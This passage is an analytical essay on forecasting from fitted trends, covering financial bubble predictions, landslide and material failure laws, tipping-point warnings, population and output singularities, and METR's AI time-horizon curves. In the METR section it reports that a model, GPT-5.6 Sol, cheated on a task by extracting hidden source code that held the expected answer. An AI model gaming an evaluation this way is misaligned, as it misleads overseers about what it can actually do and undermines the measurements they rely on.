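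The bond forecast was based on only 11 acceptable fits out of 619, compared with 69 out of 212 for Brazilian shares, so the proportion of acceptable fits might have served as a warning. The verdicts also left room for judgement, because Sornette and colleagues had not defined success precisely in advance. They said they would have liked to, but left this for later. They judged the outcomes by the largest fall, the share of days on which the price rose, and a smoothed growth rate. On 3 May 2010 they reported that gold had clearly left its bubble. Yet in the second round, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) listed gold, this time priced in Swiss francs, as a current bubble as of 12 May.

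In the third, much larger round, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) identified 27 bubbles from data up to 10 November 2010 and gave windows for the end of 25 of them. They later scored each forecast as −1, 0 or 1, a scale they call "somewhat subjective". At least 15 windows received a 1, at least five a 0 and at least three a −1. If a randomly chosen window had a 30% chance of counting as a hit, 15 or more hits in 23 independent forecasts would happen by luck about once in 2,000 experiments.

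But the forecasts were far from independent, because at least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of the last data point. If a single worldwide correction produced all the hits, the chance of getting this result by luck would be back to about 30%. By the last day of data, 23 of the 25 wider windows (5–95%) had already opened. Most of the forecasts therefore made nearly the same prediction, that markets were about to turn. That prediction was correct, but one correct prediction isn't enough to estimate how often the method works.

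A fair scoring rule would set the required size of the fall before the forecast and compare the hits with those from randomly placed windows of the same length. It would also count crashes that came without an alarm. The experiment could not do this because the group selected only the strongest signals from thousands of price series. Brée and colleagues ran a similar check on a claim that the model produces few false alarms. An earlier paper had identified five bubbles in the S&P 500 between 1950 and 2008 and stated that all of them preceded well-known crashes. Brée and colleagues defined a crash as a fall of more than 15% within 12 weeks and found 12. Only two followed the identified bubbles, so by this definition three of the five alarms were false and the method missed 10 of the 12 crashes.

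*Testing for financial crashes* examined 11 crashes in the Hong Kong index between 1970 and 2008. Only seven of the fits had parameters within the ranges that Johansen and Sornette specified. The model could have predicted the fall during the 2008 financial crisis, but the results depended on how much data went into the fit. Overall, the evidence gives some support for treating an accelerating price as a sign of increased risk, but much less for trusting the predicted date.

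### Rupture tests and landslides

The same formula is better suited to materials testing. Engineers use the accelerating sound of cracks to predict the load at which a pressure tank will burst. In the formula, the load replaces time and the breaking load replaces t_c. Sornette reports excellent fits for carbon-composite tanks carried on rockets, and says that the European aerospace industry routinely uses the method to assess composite structures. Engineers have advantages that investors lack. They control the load, they can break more tanks of the same design, and they know that every tank will burst if the load keeps rising, so they only have to predict the breaking load.

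Landslide forecasters have long used a simpler rule. Before many slopes fail, their speed grows roughly as 1/(t_c − t), where t_c is the time of failure, so the inverse speed falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t_c. If a slope moves at 1 cm a day, and at 2 cm a day ten days later, the inverse speed has fallen from 1 to 0.5 days per cm. Extending the line predicts failure in another ten days. But slopes often move in bursts, which makes the line hard to draw.

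The oscillations in LPPLS can describe such bursts. Lei and Sornette (2025), in *Generalized failure law for landslides, rockbursts, glacier breakoffs, and volcanic eruptions*, fitted it to 109 past events and reported that it performed better than a smooth power law. This is a much larger sample than the early studies of market crashes used. But it includes only disasters, and no slopes that accelerated and then came to rest, so it can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate.

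A warning can be useful without an exact date. In May 2025, Swiss authorities evacuated about 300 people from the village of Blatten because the mountain above it was breaking up. Nine days later a glacier collapsed and buried most of the village. The evacuation would have worked just as well if the collapse had come a week earlier or later. Someone betting against a bubble needs more precise timing, because betting a few months too early can be ruinous.

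### Predicting and preventing dragon-kings in a circuit

The clearest demonstration of prediction is *Predictability and suppression of extreme events in a chaotic system* (Cavalcante, Oriá and colleagues, 2013), which used two almost identical chaotic electronic circuits. One circuit, the "master", drove the other, the "slave". They usually moved in step, but noise and small differences between them occasionally caused a burst, in which they moved apart before returning to synchrony. Most burst sizes approximately followed a power law with μ = 1, but the distribution also had a clear peak at very large sizes.

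Cavalcante and colleagues knew that these bursts came from the point where the voltages and current are all zero, because the synchronized motion is extremely unstable there. If the circuits pass close to this point and stay there long enough, a tiny difference between them grows into a huge one. They therefore monitored the master's distance from zero. The largest bursts followed long stays below a distance of 0.5, a threshold chosen to minimize false predictions.

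They then used the warning to prevent the bursts. Whenever the master was below the threshold, extra feedback pushed the slave towards the master. The pushes were about 3% of the system's size and were active 1.5% of the time, yet they eliminated the largest bursts and left the small and medium ones unchanged.

The total probability of the very large bursts was about what the power law would have given if it had continued indefinitely. Cavalcante and colleagues infer that the circuit limits how large a burst can grow, so bursts that would have been spread along a long tail pile up near the maximum instead. Extrapolating the power law here would have given roughly the right frequency for very large bursts, but the wrong sizes. The warning sign indicated when the next one would come, which no fit to the sizes could do.

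This was an easy case because the system has only six variables, its equations are known, and researchers knew which unstable point to watch. They can also measure the important variables continuously and record as many bursts as they need. Nobody has comparable equations for a stock market or a fault. Cavalcante and colleagues say it is an open question whether researchers can easily find the unstable states responsible for extreme events in other systems. *Using reservoir computer to predict and prevent extreme events* (2020) used a reservoir computer, a kind of neural network that learns from a system's past behaviour, to suppress the bursts in a simulation of the same circuits. Learning from data could remove the need for known equations, but only if the data contain the behaviour that leads to an extreme event.

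### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Some systems have a stable state that gradually weakens until it disappears, and the system then tips into another state. As the stable state weakens, the forces that return the system to it also weaken, so the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Scientists call this critical slowing down. Cavalcante and colleagues cite an experiment in which laboratory populations of yeast showed this slowing.

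In a simple model, each month's deviation from the stable state is β times the previous month's, plus a random shock. The correlation between one month's deviation and the next is β, and *Prediction* gives the variance of the deviations as the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − β². As the tipping point approaches, β rises towards 1, so the warning signs are rising correlation and rising variance.

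| β | Months for a deviation to halve | Variance, as a multiple of the shocks' variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

An observer can therefore watch for increases in both the correlation and the variance without knowing the system's equations. However, these signs can also appear because the shocks themselves become larger or last longer, or because the measuring instruments change. The method also gives no warning if a single large shock tips a system that was still recovering quickly.

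Predicting when a system will tip requires further assumptions. In the standard model of a tipping point, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line if outside pressure increases steadily, and it reaches zero when the system tips. Suppose that this square has fallen from 4 to 3 over fifty years. Extending the line puts the tipping point another 150 years away. If the current value is really 3.5, the tipping point is 350 years away, and if it is 2.5, about 83. Predicting the date from warning signs therefore still means extrapolating a fitted trend, and small errors in that trend change the date a lot.

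### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

Climate scientists have disagreed over this step. The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth, and it may have a tipping point beyond which it would collapse. Continuous direct measurements across the Atlantic began only in 2004, so the record is too short to detect a gradual loss of stability. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) instead used sea surface temperatures in the northern Atlantic since 1870, adjusted for global warming, as an indirect measure.

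They found that both variance and correlation had increased. They then fitted the standard tipping model, assuming that the pressure on the circulation had increased steadily since the 1920s and would continue to. Their best estimate for the collapse was 2057, with a 95% interval from 2025 to 2095.

In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) questioned the assumptions that the pressure grows steadily and that the circulation follows this simple model up to its tipping point. They doubted that temperatures in one region represent the strength of the whole circulation. They also pointed out that ships took far fewer measurements in the nineteenth century than later, and that researchers have filled the gaps by estimation. Random measurement errors lower the correlation between successive months,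 so better coverage can raise the correlation even if nothing in the ocean has changed.

When Ben-Yami and colleagues allowed for different temperature measures and data sets, the predicted dates ranged from 2050 to 8065. The interval of 2025 to 2095 covered only uncertainty within one model fitted to one version of the data, much as the confidence interval for a tail exponent assumes that the power law continues. Their result doesn't show that the circulation is safe or settle whether it is losing stability. A planner could reasonably take a loss of stability as a reason to prepare for a collapse, but should not treat 2057 as its likely date.

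## Extrapolating growth over time

The 2057 date for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation came from extending a single curve. Forecasts of population, economic output and technology usually work the same way. They depend on how the speed of growth changes as the quantity gets larger, and we often can't determine that from the early part of a curve.

### One equation, several futures

Many growth forecasts start from this equation:

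dA/dt = kA^r

A is the quantity, dA/dt is how fast it grows, k sets the pace, and r sets how strongly a larger A speeds up further growth. The philosopher Toby Ord reviews the possible cases in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on feedback in AI research. If r is 0, A grows at a constant speed. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of growth, which gives exponential growth with a fixed doubling time.

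If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With k = 1, a starting value of 1 and r = 1.1, the first doubling takes 0.67 units of time and each later one about 7% less than its predecessor. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 10 units of time, so the curve has a finite-time singularity at time 10. The general solution for r above 1 is:

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − t/t*)^(1/(r−1)), where t* = 1 / ((r − 1) · k · A₀^(r−1))

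Here A₀ is the starting value and t* the date of the singularity.

Growth can also flatten, as in the logistic curve, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where K is a ceiling. As Ord points out, this is the exponential equation minus a term that is tiny at first and eventually dominates. The table compares the three curves, all with k = 1 and a starting value of 1.

| Time | Logistic, ceiling of 10,000 | Exponential, r = 1 | Singular, r = 1.1 |
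|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 7.38 | 7.39 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 146 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 2,297 | 2,981 | 9.8 million |
| 12 | 9,421 | 162,755 | no value after time 10 |

Real data are harder to classify than the table suggests, because the forecaster must also estimate k from measurements that contain errors. Suppose the data come from the r = 1.1 curve and end at time 2. An exponential with a growth rate of 1.12 instead of 1 stays within about 3% of that curve up to then. If each measurement is off by about 10%, the forecaster needs roughly 120 of them before the upward bend is typically twice its standard error. Yet at time 5 the fitted exponential gives 257, a quarter of the true value. With data up to time 5, the bend would be about ten times as large, and half a dozen measurements would be enough to detect it.

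A ceiling is also hard to detect from early data. A logistic curve falls short of the matching exponential by about A/K, where A is the current level and K is the ceiling, so at 5% of the ceiling the shortfall is only 5%. With 10% errors, the shortfall in a single measurement doesn't reach two standard errors until the curve is at about a fifth of its ceiling. By then, the curve is only two doubling times from the halfway point, where the percentage growth rate has dropped by half. S-shaped curves fitted to AI capabilities have the same problem.

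The predicted date of a singularity is just as sensitive to estimation error. In the example, the date equals 1/(r − 1), so an estimate of r = 1.10 ± 0.05 gives a date anywhere from 6.7 to 20.

Faster-than-exponential growth doesn't have to end in a singularity. If dA/dt is some function f(A), the time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ upward, and growth ends in a singularity only if that integral is finite. Ord's counterexample is f(A) = A · ln A. Starting from 2, this curve reaches 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2 and 1.1 million at time 3, but it is finite at every time.

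Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A model with a singularity must stop matching reality before t*, but he thinks it can still be a good model if it describes a large part of the growth better than equally simple alternatives. That standard is reasonable for explaining past growth, but a forecaster also needs to know when the model will stop working, and t* is only the latest possible date.

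### The population singularity of 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast of this kind reached its date in 2026. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

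N is the population and t is the year. In the growth equation, r is about 2, so a population twice as large had twice the percentage growth rate, and each doubling took about half the time left until the singularity.

In most species, a larger population means more competition for food, which slows growth and leads to a logistic curve. The three argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population is better at producing food and overcoming hazards. Ord describes later work by the economist Michael Kremer, who also found that population growth rates over the last million years were roughly proportional to population size.

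The curve typically came within 7% of the estimates, and the singularity date had a standard error of 5.5 years. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date, 2026.87, does fall in mid-November, but the standard error is far too large to identify a day. Von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have dated the singularity with the data of their time. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The estimate would therefore have become more precise for over a thousand years, up to a time when the growth it described was about to change.

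For three decades the forecast did well. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), it was more accurate than many demographic projections in the 1970s and 1980s. If anything, the actual population was above the curve. In 1987 Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in *Science*, and the mathematician Brad Willms observes that the population was also above the curve in 1994 (Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*). The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993.

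The mechanism had failed much earlier. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* cites Cohen as saying that the population growth rate peaked in the early 1960s. Under the formula, it should have kept rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.9% in 1993. The total population stayed close to the formula's prediction for so long partly because it started higher, at roughly 3 billion people in 1960 compared with the formula's 2.8 billion. Comparing growth rates instead of totals would have revealed the change in the growth pattern well before 1993.

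Growth slowed because people had fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Cohen says that von Foerster didn't allow for this choice. That is true of the formula, but the last part of the paper argues that society should control its own growth, and estimates that this would require cutting the birth rate by about half. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, describes it as tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* and says von Foerster expected some form of self-regulation. So von Foerster had thought of the mechanism that would end the trend, but he couldn't have estimated from the 24 data points when it would take over.

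About 8.3 billion people were alive when the date arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*. The formula gives that number for 2004. For mid-2024 it gives 76 billion, when the actual population was 8.2 billion. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slow decline.

Later fits suggest that the original standard error was too small. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the curve by eye, and finds that a singularity around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well. *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, by the physicist Victor Yakovenko, refits population growth with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. It puts the singularity in 2030, close to the original date, but the hyperbolic growth begins only around 1700. Before that, the population first grew exponentially, with a time constant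 of about 3,000 years, and then gradually accelerated. If he is right, the hyperbolic growth that von Foerster traced over two millennia lasted less than three centuries before the growth rate peaked.

### Singularities in world output

Economic output has had a similar history, and its growth did not slow as sharply when birth rates fell. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) found that both population and output had grown faster than exponentially for most of recorded history. They estimated a common critical date of 2052 ± 10 years, which they interpreted as an abrupt transition to a new regime, not a literal infinity. They suggested that this transition had already begun, because population growth had peaked around 1970. This makes the forecast hard to refute, because slower growth before 2052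 would fit both their interpretation and the expectations of the model's critics.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, the economist David Roodman (2020) added random shocks to the growth equation to represent events such as wars, epidemics and lucky discoveries, and fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The shocks can change the date when modeled output becomes infinite, so the model gives a probability distribution of dates, with a median of 2047. Roodman notes that growth in recent decades has been slower than the model would predict. He takes the infinity as a sign that the human trajectory is unstable, and thinks another economic explosion is possible, most plausibly through AI.

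The main dispute is about the data. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that estimates of output before modern times are too unreliable to establish a steady acceleration. The record could instead consist of a few periods of roughly exponential growth, separated by the agricultural and industrial revolutions. A date for the next explosion can be extrapolated from the past if growth is one accelerating process, but if it came in separate periods, a further acceleration would need a new cause, and the old growth rates would be little help in predicting when it might arrive. Yakovenko's finding that population growth changed character around 1700 fits separate periods somewhat better, though it concerns people, not output.

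The feedback that drove past growth may also no longer operate. More people once meant more inventions, which supported more people. Scott Alexander dates the break in this loop to the 1960s, when population growth slowed (Alexander (2019), in *1960*), and suggests that AI could restart it by turning money into researchers. If he is right, the fitted singularity describes a loop that has stopped, and a loop restarted by AI could run at a different speed.

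### How often technologies jump off their line

Progress sometimes departs from a fitted curve in a single jump. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such jumps in the history of technology. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the group collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress, partly by offering a bounty, and then searched for historical data on related measures. The group deliberately looked for trends likely to contain jumps.

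The researchers measured each jump in years of past progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. The researchers usually assumed that the earlier trend was linear or exponential, and called a jump "robust" if they judged it a clear departure from an established trend.

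Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports the results for 37 trends:

| Size of the jump | How clear the earlier trend was | Events |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 years | Clear | 10 |
| 10 to 100 years | Clear | 5 |
| At least 10 years | Unclear | 48 |

Large robust jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, or about a 1% chance per decade. They accounted for 14% of all the progress in the data, and about a third of the trends had at least one. AI Impacts (2015) treats the frequency as only a loose upper bound for similar technologies because of how the group chose its cases. *a prior for technological discontinuities* counts big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guesses that closer study would confirm about four, or 8%, as large and robust. It adds that even 8% may be too high.

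AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains that the count also leaves out measures that start from zero. This is sensible, because the first unit of any new product is infinitely many years ahead of a flat line at zero. But it means we can't use the 1% to estimate the chance that a technology will start having an effect nobody had measured before.

The steamship Great Eastern shows how much the size of a jump depends on the assumed curve. At its launch in 1858, it was about six times as large by volume as any other ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the largest Royal Navy warships because no long record was available for ships in general.

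| Measure and assumed trend | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|
| Cargo tonnage, exponential | 416 |
| Weight (displacement), exponential | 407 |
| Cargo tonnage, hyperbolic | 11 |

The hyperbolic curve follows the growth equation with r = 4 and fits the warships well. It also becomes infinite around 1869, so no ship built in 1858, however large, could have been more than 11 years ahead of it. A small lead over this curve therefore doesn't show that the Great Eastern was an ordinary step. The lead also depends on the measure used. By length, Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* puts the ship only about 40 years ahead.

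Iron hulls had made much larger ships possible, but AI Impacts also attributes the Great Eastern to poor financial decisions. The ship never had enough passengers or cargo, and its owners sold it for laying telegraph cables. A longer ship did not appear until 1899. A forecaster who took the Great Eastern as the start of a new trend would have been wrong for forty years.

Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of these, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace warns that this observation was quick and needs checking. If the pattern holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards, and not just move the old trend line upward. High-temperature superconductors followed this pattern. Physicists had thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but between 1986 and 1988 a new family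 of materials raised the record from around 30 to about 125 kelvin.

The ten large jumps had various causes. Nuclear weapons used a newly discovered source of energy. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives relative to TNT had risen from around 0.5 to 2, and in 1945 it reached about 4,500. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired a shell 25 miles high when the known record was about one mile. Grace suggests that this had been feasible for some time, but that nobody had wanted such an inaccurate weapon until Germany set out to frighten Parisians. Trends in features of products, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for trends in other measures.

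Some of the jumps happened when one steadily improving technology overtook another. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but those gains could not affect the crossing record until a plane could fly that far. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at up to 30 miles an hour, a speed that liners averaged by 1909. If that plane had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend.

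The same thing happened in 1957, when intercontinental missiles cut the time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A curve fitted to the speeds of ships and planes could not have predicted this. But Grace argues that someone who also followed the speed of rockets could plausibly have done so, because a ballistic missile needs a certain speed to travel that far, and that speed was much higher than any plane's. The forecaster would have had to extrapolate a separate curve for rockets, which had not yet set any record on the curve for ships and planes.

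## Trend lines for AI capabilities and how their forecasts have fared

The best-known growth curve in AI tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, a research non-profit, published it in March 2025 and has since added newer models. The curve plots each system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. In the first version, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

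### How METR estimates a time horizon

The current test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score all of them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, and METR sets a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. For example, if two people succeed in 40 and 90 minutes, the task's length is 60 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the tasks have no usable measurement, so METR uses an expert's estimate of the time instead.

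Each AI model then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time in minutes. α reflects how capable the model is, and β how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is 2^(α/β), the value of t at which the right side is zero. If a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.6, the curve gives it a 77% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 23% chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 12 minutes.

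A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's model GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

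METR gets the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using the models that had the longest horizon when they came out. If the slope is b per day, the doubling time is ln 2 / b days. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the horizons without using the release dates, so the method doesn't force the points onto a straight line.

### One record, three growth rates

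The line's slope depends heavily on where the fit begins. METR's January update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), gives doubling times for three periods. The last column of the table extends each trend two years from Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025 and has an estimated horizon of 320 minutes.

| Period fitted | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon two years after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
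| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 7-fold | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 1,600 hours |

In 40-hour weeks, these horizons are just under two weeks, about six weeks and about 40 weeks. The longest is 23 times the shortest, although all three come from the same record.

If growth sped up in 2024, the longest window averages the old and new rates, so its forecast will be too low. The shortest window contains few models, so it mostly adds noise if the rate didn't change. The growth rate also depends on which tasks are in the test. The January update replaced or revised many tasks and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or tenfold growth a year, compared with 17-fold on the updated ones. METR attributes the difference mainly to a slight change in the mix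 of task difficulty, which lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for recent ones.

Evidence soon favoured the faster rates. A month after making forecasts in January 2026, a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that those for software engineering already felt much too conservative. At the 2019–2025 rate, the longest time horizon would have reached a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. But by May, METR had estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours".

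Mythos came about four months after Opus 4.5. Starting from the Opus 4.5 estimate, the three rates in the table predict horizons of roughly 8, 10 and 14 hours for that date. The Mythos estimate is above all three, but its 95% interval is 8.5 to 55 hours, so it is clear evidence against only the slowest rate. The starting point is also uncertain, because the interval for Opus 4.5 was about 2.8 to 12.2 hours.

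### Why the test stops working at 16 hours

METR posted a notice when it added Mythos that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks on both sides of that point. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites the news site The Decoder. A model with a true success rate of 50% on five such tasks would have a 19% chance of solving at least four and a 19% chance of solving at most one. Repeating the attempts helps little, because all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

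The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR called the test nearly saturated. The interval for Mythos spans a factor of 6.5, or almost 11 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The test therefore can't show whether growth sped up or slowed down in mid-2026.

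Cheating made the next models even harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

METR published a new version of the test on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially on the new version, but models do worse on tasks that require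 judgement than on coding.

The trend is more reliable than any single point on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. Multiplying every task's length by the same factor shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

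### Has growth already begun to flatten?

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that growth in AI capabilities might already have begun to slow. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where it stops getting steeper, was 6 June 2025. A sigmoid of this kind is at half its ceiling at that point. METR's estimates for the leading models on either side of that date were 94 and 109 minutes, so the implied ceiling was a little over three hours.

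Later models went far beyond that. METR had already published an estimate of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, but this model is not among the 15. That estimate alone would not have refuted the curve, because its interval began at 110 minutes, but the lower limit of 8.5 hours for Mythos does refute it.

The sigmoid had seemed to fit much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But because these errors are measured in minutes rather than logarithms, the comparison depends almost entirely on the most recent models. If a curve gives 2 minutes for an early model whose horizon is 2 seconds, it is wrong by a factor of 60 but adds only about 4 to the sum of squared errors. If it gives 150 minutes for a model with a horizon of 173 minutes, it is wrong by only 13% but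 adds 529. METR had fitted its line to minimize errors in the logarithm, so a comparison in minutes puts it at a disadvantage. The sigmoid also has one more parameter, and the test used the same data as the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call the comparison unfair.

Their second model is more interesting because it proposes a mechanism. Since 2024, AI companies have trained models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Ge and colleagues treat this as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying model:

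horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning each follow their own sigmoid. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning, so combined growth could look exponential for a while even though neither component could sustain it.

They support this with a theorem about a simplified version, a product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection, every factor grows exponentially, and the product grows like e^(kx), where x is time. Once a factor passes its inflection, it nearly stops contributing to the growth. With three factors and inflections at times 4, 8 and 12, the growth rate is about 3 at time 0, 2 at time 6, 1 at time 10 and close to 0 after time 14. The product grows until the last factor levels off, so an observer may see a rising curve long after most of the factors have leveled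 off.

But in this simplified product the percentage growth rate can only fall, because no factor's percentage growth rate ever rises. METR's data show the opposite, with faster growth after 2023. The fitted model can reproduce this, because the 1 in the formula keeps reasoning from mattering until it is large enough. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of factors. If researchers keep finding new ones, growth need not stop, and Ge and colleagues say that whether new factors will keep appearing can be judged only from knowledge of the field.

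This model's projection nearly matched METR's exponential until about July 2026. If the horizon had grown at METR's 2019–2025 rate from the last AI model in their data, it would have reached roughly six and a half hours by then. The whole interval for Mythos lies above that, so both curves were too low.

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, lists the paper first among its examples of trends that forecasters wrongly expected to flatten. The second example is solar power, where the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook predicted year after year that installation would level off, but it kept growing at the same rate. The third is United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline slowing from the moment of the forecast. Alexander agrees that every exponential eventually flattens, but he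 argues that this is no reason to expect it to happen just when somebody is fitting the curve.

That is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a forecast merely because exponentials end. The list is weaker evidence of how often trends continue, because Alexander chose it for its failures. Von Foerster's population curve would belong on a list of trends that stopped. Alexander himself mentions airspeed records, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. He says the best guide is to understand the process behind the trend. For example, an engineer could have calculated the limit of the last type of jet engine.

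His ranking is also somewhat harsh on the paper. Ge and colleagues say they are not offering a rigorous forecast, only showing that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. But they also write that the data do not support exponential growth and that the inflection point has already passed. The later models are evidence against both claims. Their narrower point still holds, as it does for any logistic curve, that early data cannot show where growth will level off. METR gives the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve.

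### Why equal multiples are not equal progress

Neither side of that dispute questioned the vertical axis. METR assumes in its logistic formula that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, instead estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI models and fitted a flexible curve of difficulty against human time, so that the data determined the relationship.

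The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI models than shorter ones. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimates that the leading models' horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a period that covers most of the flat stretch.

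Nguyen and Fithian checked their curve by predicting results on families of tasks they left out of the fit. The curve did better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures, though most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new horizon estimate fell outside METR's 95% interval.

They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. So METR's straight line may describe a steady rise in ability, which METR's formula converts into minutes at a fixed rate.

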